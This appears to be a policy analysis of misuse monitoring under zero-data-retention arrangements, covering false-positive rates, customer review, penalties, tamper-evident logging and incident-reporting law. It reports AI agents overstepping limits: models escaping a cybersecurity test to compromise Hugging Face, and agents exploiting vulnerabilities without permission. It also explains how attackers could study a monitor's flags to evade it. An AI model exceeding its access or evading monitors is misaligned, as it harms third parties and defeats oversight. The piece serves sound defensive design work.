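The owner of a flagged key may respond too slowly to stop an attack. Customers may have seven days to review a case, and the Russian-speaking group that used stolen keys in 2026 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The developer can impose a temporary limit before the owner replies. It doesn't need to know whether a thief or the owner sent the requests, because the limit interrupts the attack in either case.

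A thief who has taken over an administrator's account, and not just a key, might be able to read the flag and close the case.

#### A dishonest employee

Companies have long monitored their staff for theft and sabotage, and Anthropic's customers wanted help extending this monitoring to AI agents. An employer can match a flag to a login, ask a manager whether the work was assigned and check what else the employee did that day, but the AI developer cannot do any of these things.

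OpenAI may still be able to identify the employee behind a flag. When a customer's staff use OpenAI's services directly, OpenAI treats their profiles as system data, which ZDR does not cover. If the staff use an internal tool with one shared key, OpenAI can identify only the company.

The employer has less reason to act if the employee broke the rules for the company's benefit, for example by hacking a competitor's network. An employee on the security team might also receive the flag about their own activity. A company can reduce that risk by sending every case to a second department, such as legal.

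#### An end user of a customer's product

The software company in the earlier example loses a paying customer when it removes an abusive user. It has a stronger reason to do so if it could otherwise lose access to the model for all its users.

OpenAI can also act alone. If it has high confidence that a user violated its policies, it blocks that user's safety identifier from its models. It cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a wrongly blocked user would presumably need a new one from the software company. Abusers would also want new identifiers, so the software company would have to distinguish them from wrongly blocked users.

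Customers can have OpenAI's warnings and deactivation notices about an identifier sent to their investigation or support team. But identifiers do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs or sessions. If the software company sends them with requests from its chat but not from its image tool, OpenAI can't connect a user's activity in the two.

If the abuser works at the bank, the software company receives the flag but doesn't know what the bank asked its engineer to do. It has to pass the case to the bank, and it may hesitate to tell a client that one of the client's employees looks like an attacker.

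#### A malicious customer

Suppose a group of criminals registers a security consultancy, passes the developer's checks and uses the model to break into companies. The consultancy stores the prompts and receives the alerts. When a transcript is flagged, the criminals review it as the consultancy's security team and report that it belongs to an authorised test.

The alerts even help the criminals, who can compare the conversations that the monitor flagged with those it didn't flag, work out what it detects, and change their methods. A developer could withhold the transcript numbers, but then honest customers would not know which conversations to investigate.

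The developer's main protection is to keep such customers out. On its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, Anthropic asks organisations to fill in a form so that it can confirm their eligibility, and OpenAI approves ZDR customers in advance. But a customer may change owners after the check.

Once a flag arrives, the developer can compare its time and category with evidence from outside the account, such as a victim's report, a shared payment card or a warning from another company. It can also suspend the customer on the flag alone. But an honest consultancy could produce the same flag and give the same explanation as a dishonest one.

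#### An AI agent exceeding its instructions

Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits a software vulnerability to enter an internal database or an outside system without permission. A customer will want to stop an agent that has entered the customer's own database. But if the agent has broken into another company's system, the customer may be liable for the damage and have a reason to keep quiet.

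The developer has its own reason to act, because a fault in the model could affect every customer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*, two unreleased OpenAI models escaped an internal cybersecurity test in 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers host AI models. OpenAI ran the test itself, so no customer's privacy terms kept it from reading what the agents had done. If a similar escape began in a ZDR customer's account, OpenAI would have to ask the customer what the agents had done.

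Flags from many customers can partly make up for the missing content. If one version of a model suddenly produces the same type of flag at fifty unrelated companies, a fault in the model is a more likely cause than deliberate misuse by an employee at each company. The developer could withdraw that version, or switch off the tool the agents were misusing, without seeing any transcripts.

### How often a flag is right

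A developer that acts alone needs to know how many of its flags are mistakes. OpenAI's announcement of Private Safety Processing gave no error rate, and The Indian Express noted that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle false positives.

In a hypothetical example, a monitor watches 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

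| Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | About 1,000 | About 998,900 | 999,900 |

The monitor produces about 1,090 flags, of which 90 (about 8%) are correct. It classifies 99.9% of honest accounts correctly, but there are so many honest accounts that the 0.1% it gets wrong far outnumber the attackers.

If the developer suspended every flagged account, it would cut off about 11 honest customers for each malicious one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Anthropic cut off a company called Belo, leaving 60 employees without Claude. Anthropic did not say in its e-mail which rule Belo had broken, and Belo could respond only through a Google form. If all 1,000 wrongly flagged accounts were Belo's size, a blanket suspension would affect 60,000 people.

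The share of malicious accounts in the example may be too low or too high. Anthropic's 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025 aren't enough to determine which, because that total, like its later ones, includes many bans for reasons other than dangerous misuse.

Screening customers in advance would reduce the number of attackers but make each flag less reliable. If the developer kept out 90 of the 100 malicious accounts, the monitor would flag nine of the remaining ten along with about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. A developer that vets its customers carefully therefore has more reason to investigate before suspending anyone.

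### What reading the text adds

Anthropic accepts that human review of a flag still adds value by "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". A reviewer who opens the conversation might find a signed agreement for a security test, or a list of stolen passwords.

If reviewers confirmed 95% of the malicious accounts in the invented example and cleared 99% of the honest ones, they would confirm about 85 attackers and wrongly confirm about ten honest customers. About 90% of the accounts on the developer's list would then be malicious, up from 8% before the review. Without the text, the developer has to get this improvement in other ways.

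#### Review by the customer

Honest customers can review their own flags, often better than the developer could, because they know their staff and projects. Suppose that 70 of the 90 correct flags concern thieves, employees or users at honest companies, and the other 20 concern malicious customers. The honest companies deal with all 70 and report that the 1,000 false flags were mistakes, but the malicious customers report that their 20 were mistakes too.

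The customers' reviews have stopped most of the abuse. But the developer now has about 1,020 denials, and only 2% of them are lies, so it has less reason than before to suspend any particular customer that denies a flag.

#### Disclosure on appeal

A customer can choose to show the developer the text. According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, the company may give details of a penalty and the reasons for it, reconsider it given new information, and reverse it if the appeal succeeds. It may also penalise people who misuse the process, for example by making manifestly unfounded complaints.

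A software company could probably settle a mistaken flag by sending OpenAI one conversation. A law firm might have to keep its clients' documents secret even if they would show that the flag was wrong. The firm could redact the documents, or both sides could ask an independent lawyer to read them and report only a conclusion. OpenAI's announcement mentions voluntary sharing but not an independent reviewer.

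A customer's refusal to share the flagged conversation is weak evidence of guilt, because honest firms with confidential work may also refuse. If the customer does share it, the text does little to show innocence unless the developer can tell that nobody has edited it.

#### Stricter thresholds

The developer can choose to act only on the strongest flags. If a stricter threshold in the invented example caught 50 attackers and wrongly flagged 10 honest accounts, five in six flags would be right, but 50 attackers would go undetected instead of 10.

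It can also wait for a second flag before suspending an account, though this gives an attacker more time. If the monitor's errors were independent, about 81 malicious accounts and one honest account would receive two flags, and nearly every suspension would be justified. But a penetration tester who does similar work every week may set off the monitor each time. If half of the 1,000 wrongly flagged accounts received a second flag, only about 14% of the accounts with two flags would be malicious.

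#### Temporary limits

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company warn a customer, or throttle, limit, suspend or end the customer's access, even if it only suspects a violation. An honest customer can usually tolerate the slower service that throttling causes for an afternoon, but an automated attack on dozens of targets may depend on speed.

A limit of this kind does little to prevent harm when one answer is enough to cause it, such as an answer that supplies a missing step in making a biological weapon. A real-time classifier has to block that answer, because a later scan would flag it only after the user had received it.

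### Penalties available without the text

AWS, Google and OpenAI all describe penalties they can impose without a complete record of the conversations. The penalties differ in severity.

| Company | What happens first | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | AWS may e-mail the account's contact address and ask about the use | Suspension from one model or all of Bedrock, for a violation or for not replying |
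| Google Cloud | Authorised staff may read flagged prompts, where the contract allows it, and ask the customer for clarification | Suspension or termination of access to Google's AI platform or its cloud services |
| OpenAI | OpenAI sends a warning to organisations that repeatedly reach high risk thresholds on GPT-5 | Loss of GPT-5 if the requests continue, usually after seven days; in other cases, a blocked end user or account, or loss of ZDR for a particular model |

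Penalizing customers for not replying suits a service like AWS's, which often has no text to examine, because the customer has to explain itself. The penalty works against abandoned accounts and some stolen ones, but a malicious company would avoid it by replying. An honest company might lose access because the message went to a former employee. AWS tells customers to keep the contact address current and monitored.

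Google Cloud can impose the heaviest penalty of the three, because a customer could lose its other cloud services along with the AI models. For many companies, those services include the website and the main database. Google usually has good evidence before it takes this step against a user of Claude Fable, because it logs every prompt. Its staff can't read the prompts that Master Agreement customers send to its own frontier model, so in those cases it would have to rely on the patterns its software finds and on the customer's answers.

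OpenAI's power to withdraw ZDR from a named customer is unusual because the penalty also lets OpenAI collect evidence. In the invented example, OpenAI could apply Safety Retention to the 1,090 flagged accounts, about 0.1% of the total, without changing anyone else's privacy settings. Its staff could then read what its classifiers flagged and identify the attackers. However, some attackers would leave after the written notice, and an honest hospital that cannot accept retention would have to stop using the model.

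A developer can also remove one capability. A consultancy that loses its approval for cyber work is again subject to the standard safeguards, but it can still use the model to write reports and ordinary software. This makes sense when the developer doubts what the customer says about its security work but has no complaint about its other uses of the model. It would not be enough against a customer that had already used the model to attack someone.

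When OpenAI chooses a penalty, it considers the severity of the violation and any earlier ones. Without the text, it may have only the monitor's estimate of the severity, and the earlier violations may be flags that nobody could check. A customer whose legitimate work keeps setting off the monitor could therefore build up a record of offences it never committed, and OpenAI might treat the next false flag more harshly.

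### Keeping customer-held records honest

The quality of an appeal or investigation depends on the customer's records. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said the difficulty with OpenAI's design is verification rather than feasibility, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He added that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

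Because the provider writes the records under EFS, the customer cannot invent them. But it may be able to delete or replace them later. Technical measures can make this harder:

| Measure | What it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Changing or deleting a record during the storage period | Documented option for ordinary Bedrock logs; not described as a condition of EFS |
| Signed and linked records | Altering a record or removing it unnoticed | Possible |
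| Refusing requests when logging stops | Using the model without leaving a record | Bedrock already refuses requests if the customer's retention setting is too strict; a cut-off when customer-held storage fails is possible |
| Outside audit | False reports about what a flagged conversation contained | Possible |

Write-once storage is the easiest to introduce because cloud companies already sell it. Trend Micro's *Enable Deletion Protection for Model Invocation Log Storage* advises companies that store their own Bedrock logs in Amazon S3 to turn on versioning, which keeps older copies of a file. It recommends combining versioning with either S3 Object Lock or a setting that requires an extra login step before anyone can delete a version. Trend Micro, a security company that sells a product for checking such settings, rates unprotected logs as a high risk.

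Object Lock has a strict mode in which even the account's owner cannot delete a record before a set date. This would stop the dishonest employee and the thief from deleting the records of their activity. A malicious customer could still leave the mode off, so the developer would have to require it and check the setting.

A digital signature would let the developer trust a conversation it had not kept. The provider would sign each record when creating it, with a secret key the customer doesn't have. If the customer later sent the conversation with an appeal, the developer could check the signature, and the check would fail if even one word had been changed.

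Signatures alone would not reveal a missing record. To detect one, the provider could link the records in a chain. It would compute a hash *dₙ* of record number *n*, then combine it with the previous link:

*hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, *dₙ*)

Here H is a hash function. The developer would keep only the latest value of *h*, which is a few dozen characters long and contains no readable text. If the customer removed or altered an earlier record, the chain would no longer produce that value. On appeal, the customer could disclose one conversation and supply only the hashes of the others. The provider would have to add a random value to each record before hashing it, so that nobody could guess short prompts from their hashes.

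A chain is useless if the customer can switch off the logging and keep using the model. OpenAI already requires customer storage for ZDR with Private Safety Processing, so a natural next step would be to reject requests whenever that storage stops accepting records. But a storage failure would then stop an honest customer's product too. The developer could allow an hour's grace, but an attacker could then use the model without logging for that hour.

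There may be no records to protect yet for some Bedrock customers, because AWS's temporary ZDR for Fable 5 and 5.1 runs until 31 December 2026.

An outside auditor could check the customer's judgement as well as its records. If a malicious customer falsely dismissed 20 flags and the auditor independently selected each dismissed case for review with a 10% probability, the chance of finding at least one false dismissal would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With only five false dismissals, it would be about 41%. The auditor could be bound by the same secrecy rules as the customer's lawyers and tell the developer only whether the dismissals were justified.

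A group of large US banks laid some of the groundwork by working with Anthropic on the conditions under which a person may look at the text. Their agreement covers access but doesn't provide for regular outside checks of how customers handle their flags.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and requires them to delete or anonymise it once they no longer need it. Preventing misuse can be such a purpose, so the regulation does not forbid 30-day logs. But a developer has to justify how much it stores, which is probably harder if a system like EFS can provide similar protection while the customer keeps the data.

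Rules on professional secrecy mostly concern who may see the text. Section 203 of Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence for doctors, lawyers and certain others to reveal their clients' secrets. They may share a secret with a service provider that needs it to do its work, but they must bind the provider to secrecy. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a model needs to process a client's letter but that the developer's staff do not need to read it.

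Laws on AI incidents require developers to tell the authorities about serious harm. The main texts set different deadlines:

| Text | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving its most capable models | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
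| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

None of these texts requires a developer to store its customers' ordinary traffic. The EU code is voluntary, but it requires its signatories, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, to keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years, including any transcripts it contains. The code also lists privacy-preserving logging as one way to monitor a model after its release, but developers can choose other methods.

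SB 53 also requires developers to keep, for five years, the unredacted versions of safety documents they publish with redactions, but this rule doesn't cover prompts. The clearest duty to preserve content still comes from the US law on child abuse material, which applies to what a provider has reported.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Many of the cases that usage policies are meant to stop would fall below this threshold. The 2025 extortion campaign against 17 organisations, for example, was probably far below it. The law also covers a few other events, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

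The deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, which can happen later when its visibility is limited. If 8% of flags are right, a flag alone is hardly enough for the developer to know that a serious incident has occurred. A customer might take seven days to review the flag, which is longer than the EU code allows for reporting a cybersecurity breach. The developer would not have missed its deadline, though, if it learned of the breach only from the customer's answer. A developer that wants to report promptly could require customers to tell it about certain categories of flag within a day.

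Even on Bedrock, these texts make the developer, not AWS, responsible for reporting incidents. Anthropic might first hear about an attack from the victim. It could still write a basic report, since SB 53 mainly requires the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. The EU code calls for more, including the chain of events and an analysis of the cause, but only to the best of the developer's knowledge.

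A court could still demand the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company has addressed whether someone suing it could obtain logs from its customers' servers. In US civil cases, a party has to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". A developer whose software has standing permission to decrypt those logs might find it harder to deny that it controls them than one that discarded the text.
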